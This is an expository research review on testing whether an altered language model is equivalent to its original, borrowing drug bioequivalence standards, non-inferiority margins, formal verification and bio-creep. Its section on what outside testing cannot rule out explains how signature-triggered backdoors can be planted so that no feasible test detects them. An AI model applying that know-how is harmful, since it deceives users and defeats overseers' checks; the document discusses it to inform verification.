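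Suppose the original model has a 90 per cent chance of answering each question correctly and the altered model always answers correctly. The churn between them is 10 per cent, well below the 18 per cent churn between two runs of the original, although the models clearly differ. Subtracting the average of the two models' own churn leaves an excess of 0.10 − (0.18 + 0)/2 = 0.01, which is the square of the 0.1 difference in their chances of answering correctly. Researchers have to run each model at least twice to calculate this excess.

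When an alteration involves fine-tuning, researchers also need to know how much the extra training changes the model's answers by itself. They can measure how often the original's answers differ from those of a control that was fine-tuned but not altered, and how often two such controls trained with different seeds differ from each other. If the altered model differs from the original on 12 per cent of questions and the control differs from it on 11 per cent, the alteration probably contributed little. But a 12 per cent difference still limits the altered model's value as a stand-in for the original, whatever the cause.

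### Drug regulators tried individual agreement

Before the FDA adopted the comparison of averages, it used the 75/75 rule, which required at least 75 per cent of volunteers to have a result for the generic between 75 and 125 per cent of their own result for the original. This rule requires agreement person by person but makes no allowance for the noise floor, so a drug could fail when compared with itself. If each person's log results vary from dose to dose with a standard deviation of 0.15, only about 77 per cent of volunteers would be expected to meet the condition, and the drug would often fail. At 0.30 the figure falls to 45 per cent, and failure is almost certain. The rule also did not control the error rate, and the FDA abandoned it in the 1980s.

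In 1990, the statisticians Anderson and Hauck raised the question again, pointing out that equal averages don't guarantee that an individual patient can safely switch products (Schall and Endrenyi, 2010, *Bioequivalence*). *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* describes an extreme case, in which the people with the highest blood levels on one product have the lowest on the other, even though the two products have the same means and variances. When the difference between products varies from person to person, statisticians call it a subject-by-formulation interaction.

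In 2001 the FDA published two further standards alongside average bioequivalence. Population bioequivalence compares the means and the total spread of results across people, which is relevant to a patient starting the drug for the first time:

[(μ_T − μ_R)² + (σ_TT² − σ_TR²)] / σ_TR² ≤ θ_P

As before, μ_T and μ_R are the mean log results for the test and reference products. σ_TT² and σ_TR² are the total variances of those results, which include variation between people and from dose to dose in the same person. θ_P is the limit.

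Individual bioequivalence is meant for a patient who switches from one product to the other:

[(μ_T − μ_R)² + σ_D² + (σ_WT² − σ_WR²)] / σ_WR² ≤ θ_I

Here σ_WT² and σ_WR² are the variances within one person, and σ_D² is the subject-by-formulation term, the variance across people of the difference between their own average results on the two products. If σ_D is 0.174, about 20 per cent of people have an average ratio outside 80 to 125 per cent, even when the overall means are equal. For references with low variability, a constant of 0.2² replaces the denominator, and the FDA's recommended allowances give a limit of

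θ_I = [(ln 1.25)² + 0.05]/0.2² ≈ 2.49

Suppose half of all patients absorb 40 per cent more from the generic and the other half absorb 29 per cent less. The ratio of geometric means is 1, so the generic passes the test for average bioequivalence if the trial has enough volunteers. But σ_D² is (ln 1.4)² = 0.113. If the two products vary equally within a person, with a standard deviation of 0.2 or less, the criterion comes to 2.83 and the generic fails.

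The FDA derived this standard by comparing two distances, the expected squared difference between the test and reference products in one person, and the same quantity for two doses of the reference. The first of these is

E(T − R)² = (μ_T − μ_R)² + σ_D² + σ_WT² + σ_WR²

The formula applies to a benchmark if each question is treated as a volunteer and scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. (T − R)² is then 1 when exactly one model is right, so the left side is the churn. On the right, the first two terms are the excess churn, and the two within-person variances add up to the average of the models' own noise floors. If neither model's answers vary from run to run, the churn is the squared net change plus the interaction term, σ_D². With a churn of 17.66 per cent and a net change of 0.58 points, the squared net change is 0.00003, so nearly all of the churn is interaction.

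### Why average bioequivalence remained the standard

The FDA dropped individual bioequivalence from its guidance in 2003. The main reason, according to Schall and Endrenyi, was that nobody had published a case in which a generic that passed the average test failed in patients. One critic called individual bioequivalence a "theoretical" solution to a "theoretical" problem. The lack of published failures is weaker evidence than a direct test of switching, but brand-name manufacturers had a strong incentive to find and publicize such failures.

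Individual bioequivalence also required each volunteer to take both products repeatedly. In the FDA's planning tables, a drug with a within-person standard deviation of 0.15 and a σ_D of 0.10 needs 14 volunteers under either standard, but four doses each instead of two. (For highly variable drugs, the scaled limit could make the individual standard cheaper.)

In the formula, one kind of difference can also offset another. If a generic lowers the within-person standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.2, the variance term is −0.05, enough to cancel a 25 per cent difference in the means. The FDA tried to limit this by also requiring the observed ratio of means to lie between 80 and 125 per cent. *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, a 2026 review, still cites such offsetting as one reason regulators make limited use of both the population and individual standards.

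By 2022, the FDA described individual bioequivalence as not in regulatory use, and population bioequivalence as mainly a tool for certain laboratory studies, such as those of inhaled medicines. However, Schall and Endrenyi trace the scaled limits that regulators use for highly variable drugs to the research on individual bioequivalence.

This history is a poor argument for judging altered models by averages alone. Unlike generic drugs, altered models don't share an active ingredient with their originals, and they have no long record of safe substitution. Repeated measurements are also much easier with models, since researchers can run both versions on thousands of questions several times without asking volunteers to return to a clinic.

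The difficulty with combined criteria applies here too, so researchers should report the net change, the excess churn and each model's noise floor separately. Which matters most depends on how the model will be used. A hospital choosing its first model may need only good average performance and stable answers, like a patient starting a drug. If its staff already rely on the original, they also need to know which answers will change. When the altered model stands in for the original, excess churn matters most.

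## The view that sameness should be built in or proved

Every test described so far runs the models on a sample of inputs, and a sample can miss a rare failure. GPT-2 XL without layer normalization failed on 3 of 10,000 sequences from The Pile. If that is the true rate, a test of 1,000 sequences would miss the problem about 74 per cent of the time. A larger test would be more likely to catch it, but no test covers every possible input.

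Some researchers prefer alterations that cannot change the model's output. If an algebraic identity shows that the old and new formulas are equal, they agree on every input, so no test set or error tolerance is needed. Where no identity exists, these researchers look for a proof that the difference between the two models' outputs stays within a bound.

### Folding layer normalization into the next weights

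In the earlier formula for layer normalization, γ(x − μ)/σ + β, let z be the normalized list (x − μ)/σ, and call γ the gain. The next layer multiplies by a matrix W and adds offsets b, so together the two compute

W(γ ⊙ z + β) + b = (W diag(γ)) z + (Wβ + b)

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and diag(γ) is a matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying W by diag(γ) scales each column of W by the matching gain. For example, suppose γ = (2, 0.5), a row of W is (3, 4), and z = (−1, 1). Scaling z by γ first and then applying the row gives 3 × (−2) + 4 × 0.5 = −4. The folded row is (6, 2), and applying it directly to z also gives −6 + 2 = −4. Researchers can compute the new matrix and offsets once, store them, and delete γ and β.

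Subtracting the mean can also be folded in. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes it as multiplication by a fixed matrix, with (d − 1)/d on the diagonal and −1/d everywhere else, where d is the length of the list.

Dividing by σ, however, cannot be replaced by a fixed matrix, because σ depends on the input. Doubling the input to a fixed matrix doubles the output, but normalization turns both (1, 3) and (2, 6) into (−1, 1). The first list has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The *Primer* can fold the whole layer only by holding σ constant. Baroni and colleagues made σ constant permanently, which changed the function, so they had to fine-tune.

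A second exact rewriting removes the centring step and keeps the division. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) applies it where normalization directly follows a linear layer. If engineers subtract each column's mean from that column of the layer's weight matrix, and do the same to the offsets, the layer's outputs always average zero. Centring then changes nothing, so RMSNorm, a simpler layer that only rescales, gives the same result.

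Many interpretability researchers have used such rewritings without choosing to. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), version 2 of TransformerLens, a popular software library for examining language models, folded layer normalization by default when it loaded a model. Version 3, released in April 2026, has a new loader that keeps the original weights unless the user asks for folding. Two papers on GPT-2 may therefore analyse different weights that compute the same function, and measurements taken directly from the weights may differ between them.

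Two models with identical outputs can also come to differ after further training. In an extreme case, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to rewrite any neural network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes it.

### Rounding differences

The identity holds for exact numbers, but computers round. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125. Suppose two tokens have exact scores of 17.05 and 17.03. Both round to 17, so they tie. If the rewritten model's arithmetic instead gives 17.07 for the second score, it rounds to 17.125 and the second token scores higher.

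Flips of this kind are common when only the number format changes. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same weights in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format, always choosing the most probable token. Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, 49 to 100 per cent of prompts led to different outputs. The smallest model gave different outputs on 59 of 100 mathematics problems, and in 30 of those the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the step the researchers examined. Where the outputs agreed, the median gap between the top two scores at matched steps was 5.9.

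Higher precision removes most of this. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared the outputs of one 7-billion-parameter model across computing configurations. Over 90 per cent diverged with BF16, against 2.2 per cent with 32-bit numbers. Du and colleagues tried a remedy that takes less computation, recalculating only the final scores in 32 bits, and only when the top two are within 0.001 of each other. On one type of graphics processor this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points, but the benefit disappeared when the processor handled eight or more requests at once.

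Researchers who fold weights should do the multiplication in high precision, since storing the product in BF16 can change each weight by up to 0.4 per cent. They can then tell rounding from mistakes by running both versions in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Moving to 64-bit should shrink rounding differences by a factor of several hundred million, whereas an error in the folding will stay the same size. It also helps to record e, the largest change in any score. A token can flip only where the original's top two scores lie within 2e of each other, so the number of such positions is an upper limit on the number of flips. In the 16-bit format that people use in practice, researchers should compare the differences with the original model's noise floor.

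Even when an identity is correct, the code that implements it can be wrong. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares two programs for the same model, one from the Transformers library and one from vLLM, which is designed for speed. The tool matches the steps of the two calculations using small identities, such as the fact that two differently named operations both multiply by a matrix and add an offset. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new problems that the developers confirmed. It checks some identities with a logical solver but others only on random inputs, so its verdict is not always a full proof. It works on large models because it checks the steps of the calculation without analysing what the network has learned.

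### Proving that two different networks stay close

When an alteration changes the function, a computer may still be able to prove that the change is small. The proof covers a region X of possible inputs, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a little in each pixel. Both networks, f and g, receive the same input x. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, define two common requirements:

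- ε-equivalence: the outputs f(x) and g(x) differ by less than ε for every x in X.
- Top-1 equivalence: f and g give their highest score to the same answer for every x in X.

One method uses a solver to search X for an input on which the two networks break the requirement. If the solver proves that there is none, the requirement holds throughout X. Otherwise, it returns such an input. The search is difficult because there can be so many cases. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged, so each unit has two cases and 300 units have up to 2^300 combinations. Teuber and colleagues proved that checking top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, as others had already shown for ε-equivalence. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

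A faster method calculates a range for each unit, layer by layer. Suppose a hidden value h lies between 0 and 10, and the original multiplies it by 1 and the altered network by 0.98. Separate ranges for the two outputs are 0 to 10 and 0 to 9.8, which would allow a difference anywhere from −9.8 to 10. Differential verification tracks the difference itself, 0.02h, which lies between 0 and 0.2. For whole layers, with hidden values h and h′ and weights W and W′, it uses the identity

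Wh − W′h′ = W(h − h′) + (W − W′)h′

Both terms are small if the networks are similar. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives the simplest case, two copies of one network. Tracking the difference between the copies proves that it is exactly zero, which cannot be proved by computing a separate range for each copy.

Teuber and colleagues applied this to networks that classify handwritten digits and to pruned versions of those networks, which have some weights removed. Their tool proved ε-equivalence in 352 test cases, against 175 for the best competing tool. The tool did not help with top-1 equivalence, which they consider "typically impossible" to prove over large regions because pruning always changes some answers. They proposed requiring the same answer only where the original model's confidence is at least δ. The top score then exceeds every other score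 by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is 2.2 for δ = 0.9. If no score changes by more than 1, this lead shrinks by at most 2, so every answer given with at least 90 per cent confidence stays the same.

In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) relax the requirement in another way. They object that a single rare input can make a compressed network fail, so they require only that the outputs stay within ε on a chosen share of the region, such as 99.99 per cent. This gives up much of what made proof attractive, because testing about 30,000 random inputs from the same region without a failure would support that figure with 95 per cent confidence, for a network of any size.

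### How large a network the methods can handle

The networks in this research are far smaller than language models. The largest that Teuber and colleagues checked has 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and Li and colleagues used similar ones. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare one network's outputs on two similar inputs. They still tested their method on aircraft collision avoidance and standard sets of small images.

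Proofs are harder for transformers because attention and normalization involve exponentials and division. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) tried to prove that an edit removes one skill from a model and leaves another intact. Their exact solver could handle a simplified transformer that reads six tokens and represents each with 8 numbers. For a standard design, they had to use ranges and reached two layers and 64 numbers per token, compared with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token in GPT-2 Small. The guarantee for the standard design also covers only small changes to the numbers that represent the tokens. Replacing a single token moves these numbers about 324 times as far as the certified distance for removing the skill.

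Proofs about larger models establish much less:

| Work | Model | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Verifiable Transformers* | GPT-2-sized | A circuit of three connections that closes quotation marks, on 1,280 listed prompts |
| *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | Any combination of sign changes to 21,874 weights in the final layer |

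The second result covers 2^21,874 possible edits, but only edits to the layer that produces the scores. The guarantee limits the risk of a changed prediction over a population of inputs, so predictions may still differ on some inputs.

Theoretical results offer little hope of a general method for proving that two models behave the same. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies simplified transformers in which each attention head looks at a single position. It proves that deciding whether two of them accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the models. The result assumes texts can be any length. A real model has a limited context and fixed precision, so one could in principle test every input, but there are far too many.

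### What testing from the outside cannot rule out

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that no feasible test can replace a proof of sameness when the person who supplied the model is dishonest.

Their construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. A dishonest trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the trainer wants. The trainer can give any input a valid signature by changing it slightly. To everyone else, the model appears to behave exactly like the original, because finding an input on which they differ would require forging a signature.

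The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, that the tester has a realistic amount of computing time, and that somebody planted the backdoor and kept the key. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all modern cryptography also requires them. Under these assumptions, no efficient procedure that only queries the two models can reliably find a difference. Even a tester who reads the weights cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor, though they might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from someone who reads all the weights, but they proved this only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer of random features.

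Someone has to add a signature check deliberately, so this result matters most to people who receive an altered model from someone they don't trust. They could repeat the alteration themselves from trusted weights, but they would also need to supply their own random numbers, because in the simple networks tampering with the random numbers was enough to plant a backdoor.

Alterations made in good faith can also leave differences that tests miss. Uddin and colleagues proved that for any fixed, finite set of test inputs, some edited network passes every test but keeps the unwanted skill in a small region between those inputs. They then searched 160 ordinary trained networks with four or five inputs and found three such cases. Each had passed a full grid of tests and 1,000 random inputs before a solver found the surviving skill.

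But those regions were very small. Two million random inputs all missed one of them, so with 95 per cent confidence it occupies less than about 1.5 millionths of the input space. The theorem does not cover random testing, which can put an upper bound on how often an alteration made in good faith fails on the kind of input sampled, though it cannot rule out failures entirely. In GPT-2 XL, where nobody was hiding anything, ordinary text was enough to expose the failure.

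### Where proof can settle the question

For an exact rewriting, an identity is better evidence than any test, and only the code and the rounding still need checking. However, the alterations that an identity can justify tend to simplify the network least. For example, folding in the gain tidies the formula but leaves the division by σ, through which almost every component affects every later one.

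Researchers can sometimes guarantee that an altered model behaves the same by keeping whatever the alteration would discard. If they insert a sparse autoencoder and then add back the difference between the true activations and its reconstruction, the model's output does not change. But the autoencoder does not explain the part they add back, which may be important to the model's behavior.

Retraining almost always changes the function a model computes, so there is no equality to prove. A bound on the difference would be valuable, but nobody can yet calculate a useful one for a whole language model. The practical course is to divide the alteration into steps. In the layer-normalization work, one step replaces σ with a constant and fine-tunes the model, and another folds the resulting constants into the weights. An identity proves that the folding leaves the function unchanged. The effect of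 the fine-tuning has to be tested, and the researchers must decide how large a difference they will accept.

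## How large a difference may be allowed

For most generic tablets, the FDA has set standard limits of 80 to 125 per cent for the amount of drug in the blood relative to the original drug. Trials that count deaths, strokes or cures have no standard limits, so drugmakers have to work out a margin for each disease and each comparison drug. Their reasoning is useful for language models because it starts from the comparison drug's effect.

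### How much of a drug's effect may be lost

FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) deals mainly with diseases, such as heart attacks, for which a placebo would be unethical because an effective treatment exists. Trials instead test whether the new drug is non-inferior to the established one, meaning not worse by more than a chosen margin. To set it, the drugmaker estimates M1, the whole effect of the established drug compared with placebo, and then chooses M2, the largest loss of that effect that would be acceptable for patients. M2 normally serves as the margin.

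The trial of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, is an example of this calculation. In earlier placebo-controlled trials, an older drug called streptokinase had lowered the death rate after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points. M1 was set cautiously at 2.1 points, the lower end of the 95% interval. A new drug had to keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The trial ruled out a death rate 1.05 points higher with reteplase than with streptokinase, and the FDA approved reteplase.

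M2 cannot be larger than M1. With a margin of 3 points, a drug that saved nobody could have passed, because it would have been only about 2.6 points worse than streptokinase. How far below M1 to set M2 is a matter of judgement. The FDA accepts a wider margin if the new drug has some other advantage, such as fewer serious side effects, and expects a narrower one if a treatment failure is irreversible. In cardiovascular trials, M2 is usually half of M1, partly because a smaller margin would require impractically large trials. Drug companies complained that the 2010 draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", but according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the FDA did not offer a new definition in the final version.

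This reasoning can show that a new drug works, but not that it is equivalent to the old one. For a claim of equivalence, the FDA expects a margin that is justified in advance and usually smaller than M2.

Without a placebo group, nobody can measure M1 in the new trial, so the drugmaker has to assume that the established drug still works as well as it did in the old trials. The FDA calls this the constancy assumption. It can fail if the patients, their other treatments or the definition of the outcome have changed. In the streptokinase trials, deaths in the placebo groups were falling, so the same proportional benefit would save fewer lives per hundred patients.

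Later trials of clot-dissolving drugs therefore used ratios. The drug alteplase reduced the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the risk on placebo. A successor that kept half of this reduction would have 0.89 times the risk on placebo, so its risk could be up to 0.89/0.78 = 1.14 times the risk on alteplase. The successor, tenecteplase, passed because the upper bound on its risk relative to alteplase was 1.104.

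### A share of the original model's advantage

The counterpart of a placebo is a degraded baseline, such as the original model with an important component switched off. Running it harms nobody, so researchers can measure M1 on the same text as the comparison itself. In work on sparse autoencoders, they often report the result as "loss recovered":

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_altered) / (L_baseline − L_original)

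An altered model recovers 100 per cent if its loss equals the original model's, and 0 per cent if its loss equals the baseline's. If the original's loss is 3.1 nats and the baseline's is 12, the difference is 8.9 nats, so a requirement of 99 per cent allows the loss to rise by 0.089 nats. In the study by Baroni and colleagues, removing layer normalization from GPT-2 Small raised the loss by less than that on every text.

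The percentage looks strict only because the baseline is so bad that uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary, with a loss of 10.8 nats, would beat it. Ternovtsii and Bilak provide a less extreme baseline. When they switched off all the experts (the small sub-networks that process each token) in one of their mixture-of-experts models, perplexity rose from 33.9 to 494.5, equivalent to an increase in loss from 3.52 to 6.20 nats. One per cent of that increase is 0.027 nats, less than a third of the allowance in the first example.

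Regulators compare drugs with placebo because they need to know whether a new drug works at all. Nobody doubts that an altered model predicts better than noise, so a more useful baseline is the model people would otherwise use, such as the next smaller one in the same family. GPT-2 XL's loss is lower than GPT-2 Large's by 0.105 nats on OpenWebText, 0.092 on The Pile and 0.061 on the filtered Pile. If an altered XL must keep half of this advantage on each dataset, the margins are 0.053, 0.046 and 0.031 nats.

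These figures also show how the constancy assumption can fail for models. A team that calculated its margin on OpenWebText and applied it to the filtered Pile would let XL lose 87 per cent of its advantage there. The choice of dataset would also determine whether XL without layer normalization passes. Based on the published intervals, the upper limit on the rise in its loss on the filtered Pile is about 0.036 nats, which is within the OpenWebText margin of 0.053 but above the filtered Pile margin of 0.031.

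### The compute that would buy back the loss

A rise in loss can also be converted into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. Assume that loss falls as compute to the power 0.05:

L = k·C^(−0.05)

If an alteration raises the loss from 2.50 to 2.53, the altered model predicts only as well as an unaltered model trained with about a fifth less compute, since (2.50/2.53)^20 = 0.79. Training a better model to offset the increase in loss would take 27 per cent more compute.

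The result depends heavily on the exponent. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues estimated about 0.05 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), but their formula lets the loss fall towards zero. In *Training compute-optimal large language models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted a curve with a floor of 1.69 nats, below which the loss cannot fall however much compute is used. If model size and training data are scaled in the best proportion, the loss above the floor is proportional to compute to the power −0.154. A model with a loss of 2.50 is 0.81 nats above the floor, and raising its loss by 0.03 makes it equivalent to a model trained with (0.81/0.84)^(1/0.154) = 0.79 of the compute. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the curve in *Chinchilla Scaling* and found a higher floor and a steeper slope, but their numbers also give 0.79.

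The assumption holds up well near 2.5 nats, but not at lower losses. At 2.0 nats, the simple formula equates a rise of 0.03 nats to 26 per cent of training compute, but the curve by Hoffmann and colleagues gives 45 per cent. A fixed margin in nats therefore allows a larger difference in compute as models improve. The floor also depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so the conversion is most reliable with a curve fitted to the same family of models.

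These curves describe separate models, each with a well-chosen size. Training one model for longer usually lowers the loss by less. In the mixture-of-experts study, the last 10,000 of 50,000 training steps lowered the loss by 0.013 nats, while the simple formula would predict about 0.039 for that 25 per cent increase in compute. The models were small and had seen the same text about 14 times, which may explain much of the shortfall.

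### A multiple of the noise floor

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed end with slightly different losses, and researchers rarely care which one they get. They could therefore set the margin at, say, twice the typical difference between seeds. Ternovtsii and Bilak found a difference of 0.013 nats between two seeds in one design and 0.003 in another, which would give margins of 0.026 and 0.006 nats.

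Much of this variation could be chance. The researchers trained each design with three seeds, which is more than most studies use, but a standard deviation estimated from three runs is so imprecise that its 95% confidence interval extends from about half the estimate to six times it.

This approach also favors unstable training, because a noisier method gets a wider margin. Regulators limit the same problem for highly variable drugs by also restricting the observed ratio. Changing the seed can raise or lower the loss, but an alteration may raise it every time. A systematic rise as large as the noise is a real decline in performance, even if a single pair of runs can't reveal it.

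### What the errors cost

When the altered model will replace the original in a known job, researchers can calculate a margin from the consequences of errors, which none of the margins above takes into account. Suppose an office uses a model to sort 100,000 letters a year, and each misdirected letter takes 15 minutes to put right. Staff can inspect the altered model's reasoning, which saves them 500 hours of checking a year. Correcting 2,000 additional errors would take the same 500 hours, so the saving offsets an increase in the error rate of 2 percentage points. Like M1, this is a ceiling, because beyond it the alteration does more harm than good. If the office wants to keep at least half of the benefit, its margin is 1 percentage point.

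Interpretability can justify accepting slightly worse performance, as fewer side effects can for a drug. This trade-off makes sense only if staff can find and correct the errors. If a wrong answer could kill a patient, hours saved elsewhere would not make up for it. The trade-off also doesn't make sense when the altered model is a stand-in for the original, because the main risk is then a false conclusion about the original.

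A margin for errors can't be reliably converted into a margin for loss. Ternovtsii and Bilak gave three of their designs three multiple-choice tests. All three designs had passed as equivalent in loss with a margin of 0.03 nats. On the tests, with a margin of 2 percentage points, only one of the nine comparisons showed equivalence. The design with the lowest loss did worst on two of the tests. This is weak evidence because all the models scored close to chance, but it doesn't support treating a small change in loss as a guarantee about errors.

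The table shows how far apart the margins can be for a model with a loss of about 2.5 nats.

| Basis | Requirement | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 12 nats | Recover 99% of the loss | 0.095 nats |
| Next smaller model (GPT-2 on OpenWebText) | Keep half of the advantage | 0.053 nats |
| Noise floor | At most twice a seed difference of 0.013 | 0.026 nats |
| Training compute | Waste no more than 10% | 0.013 nats |
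| Cost of errors | Keep half of the office's benefit | 1 percentage point of errors |

The largest margin in nats is seven times the smallest. Margins based on comparison with a smaller model or with training compute are the easiest to defend because they convert nats into something people pay for. A margin stated as "99 per cent recovered" is the hardest to defend, unless the researchers also report the baseline's loss.

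### Half the pairs at 0.02 nats, all of them at 0.03

A small change in the margin can alter a study's conclusion. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared five routing designs. All 10 pairs of designs passed as equivalent with a margin of 0.03 nats, but only 5 did with a margin of 0.02. At the stricter margin, the data would not have supported their conclusion that routing design does not determine model quality.

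Even with a limit of 0.03 nats, one pair barely passed, because its 90% interval ended exactly on the limit, at −0.030. When the researchers allowed for correlation between neighbouring batches of test text, one version of the interval reached −0.031. The researchers still count the pair as equivalent, although this version fails their own rule.

Ternovtsii and Bilak justify the margin as well above the seed difference of 0.013 nats and below the 0.033 nats by which a conventional router beat their best design. Both figures come from their own experiments, so readers can't treat the margin as independent of the data. Converting the margin to compute shows more clearly what it permits. Under the simple formula, a difference of 0.02 nats at a loss of 3.52 is equivalent to about 11 per cent of training compute, and 0.03 nats to about 16 per cent. Ternovtsii and Bilak published results at both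 margins, so a reader who would accept the first but not the second has a reason to reject their conclusion.

### Why a margin taken from the data is only a bound

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports the smallest margin that the data would pass for several results about models that score research proposals. In one experiment, the researchers gave an older and a newer version of a scoring model the same background facts to see whether their scores would move closer together. Across 128 proposals, the gap between the versions changed by 0.060 standard deviations, and the smallest passing margin was 0.143. In the 33-proposal experiment mentioned earlier, the estimate was −0.082 and the smallest passing margin was 0.427.

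The two estimates are similar in size, but one experiment's bound is three times the other's, mainly because that experiment was smaller. If the researchers had used these bounds as margins, both experiments would have passed, and the less informative one would have had the more lenient standard. With a margin of 0.2 fixed beforehand, only the larger experiment would have shown equivalence.

The paper therefore treats such figures only as exclusion bounds. Similarly, if a trial fails to show superiority and the drugmaker picks a margin after seeing the results, the FDA does not count the trial as evidence of non-inferiority.

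### Small losses that add up

Even a well-chosen margin limits only one change at a time. Suppose a new drug keeps half of the established drug's effect, passes its trial and becomes the comparison drug for the next trial. If this happens twice more, only an eighth of the original effect is left. An eighth of streptokinase's 2.1 points would be about 0.26 points. Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep.

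Two models can each pass as equivalent to a third without passing as equivalent to each other, even when every test is sound. In the mixture-of-experts results, at a margin of 0.02 nats, the Decoupled design passes as equivalent to both the Wide and Asymmetric designs. Wide and Asymmetric do not pass as equivalent to each other, because their losses differ by 0.020 nats on average.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated how this could happen to a diagnostic program whose maker keeps updating it. They measured sensitivity (the share of sick people the program identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). To be approved, an update had to be better on at least one measure and no more than 0.05 worse on the other.

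In one simulation, each proposed update was 0.025 worse than the current version on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Each update looked like a reasonable trade, but every two updates left the program 0.0125 worse on both measures. Feng and colleagues mention attempts to make software "more interpretable" as one way such a decline could begin. In another simulation, the proposed updates first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

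| Rule for approving updates | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, rises and falls |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with all approved versions | 0.778 | 0.799 |

During the steady decline, about nine updates on average passed when each was compared with the last approved version. Sensitivity fell by 0.073, more than the margin of 0.05, and specificity fell by almost as much. Comparing each update with the first version instead prevented most of these losses.

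But comparing each update with the first version worked badly when the quality of the updates rose and fell. Once the program had improved, a much worse update could still pass because it was better than the first version. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each update with every version approved so far. Their procedure also limits the expected number of bad approvals over a set period, because a company that keeps submitting updates will eventually get a bad one through by luck. If ten alterations are each exactly as bad as the margin allows, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent.

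The stricter procedure is slower to approve good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole simulation was 0.753 with the stricter procedure and 0.771 when the reference was the last approved version. The stricter procedure also can't control errors indefinitely without becoming very slow, so Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the program thoroughly every couple of years.

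A model that serves as a stand-in needs to be compared only with the first version, provided that the test is two-sided. A stand-in that predicts better than the original also fails such a test, so later versions have no earlier improvement to lose. A replacement is allowed to improve, so its developers should also compare it with the best earlier version. In both cases, researchers who try many alterations should choose one using some of the data and test it on data they have not used. Feng and colleagues likewise test each update only on data collected after its maker proposed it.

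### Rules for updating medical AI

In the United States, a company that changes a medical device already on the market may need a new FDA review, as *Navigating regulatory and policy challenges for AI enabled combination devices* explains. This requirement suits pacemakers better than software that its maker could improve every month. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, which prompted the study by Feng and colleagues. A company would list the changes it expected to make and the tests they would have to pass. Once the FDA approved this plan, updates that met its terms would not need another review. The proposal did not specify how the tests should work.

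Congress gave the idea a legal basis in December 2022, under the name "predetermined change control plan". In guidance from December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan for AI software describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The company also has to state its criteria for accepting an update in advance, so it can't choose the margin after seeing how the update performs. A change the plan doesn't cover may still need a new review.

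China's regulator, the NMPA, normally treats a new algorithm as a major change, which requires a review, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Retraining the same algorithm on more data counts as major only if performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version. Because minor updates don't replace the registered version as the reference, this rule offers some protection against bio-creep. But it also treats a nonsignificant difference as no difference, so a company that tests its update on fewer patients is more likely to avoid a review. Removing a model's normalization layers or most of its attention connections would probably count as a new algorithm and require a review, however little the performance changed.

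## Which behaviours the tests cover, and whether they could detect a change

A margin limits the difference only in what the researchers measured. If they find that the original and altered models' losses on web text differ by less than 0.02 nats, they have not shown how the altered model handles Korean or responds to a request for help with a burglary.

Ordinary text is the easiest to cover, because researchers can score millions of tokens of it. They have to choose unfamiliar text deliberately. A good test set includes code, tables, other languages and odd formatting that the fine-tuning text lacked, because a model can fail on such text, as GPT-2 XL did on tabs and form feeds.

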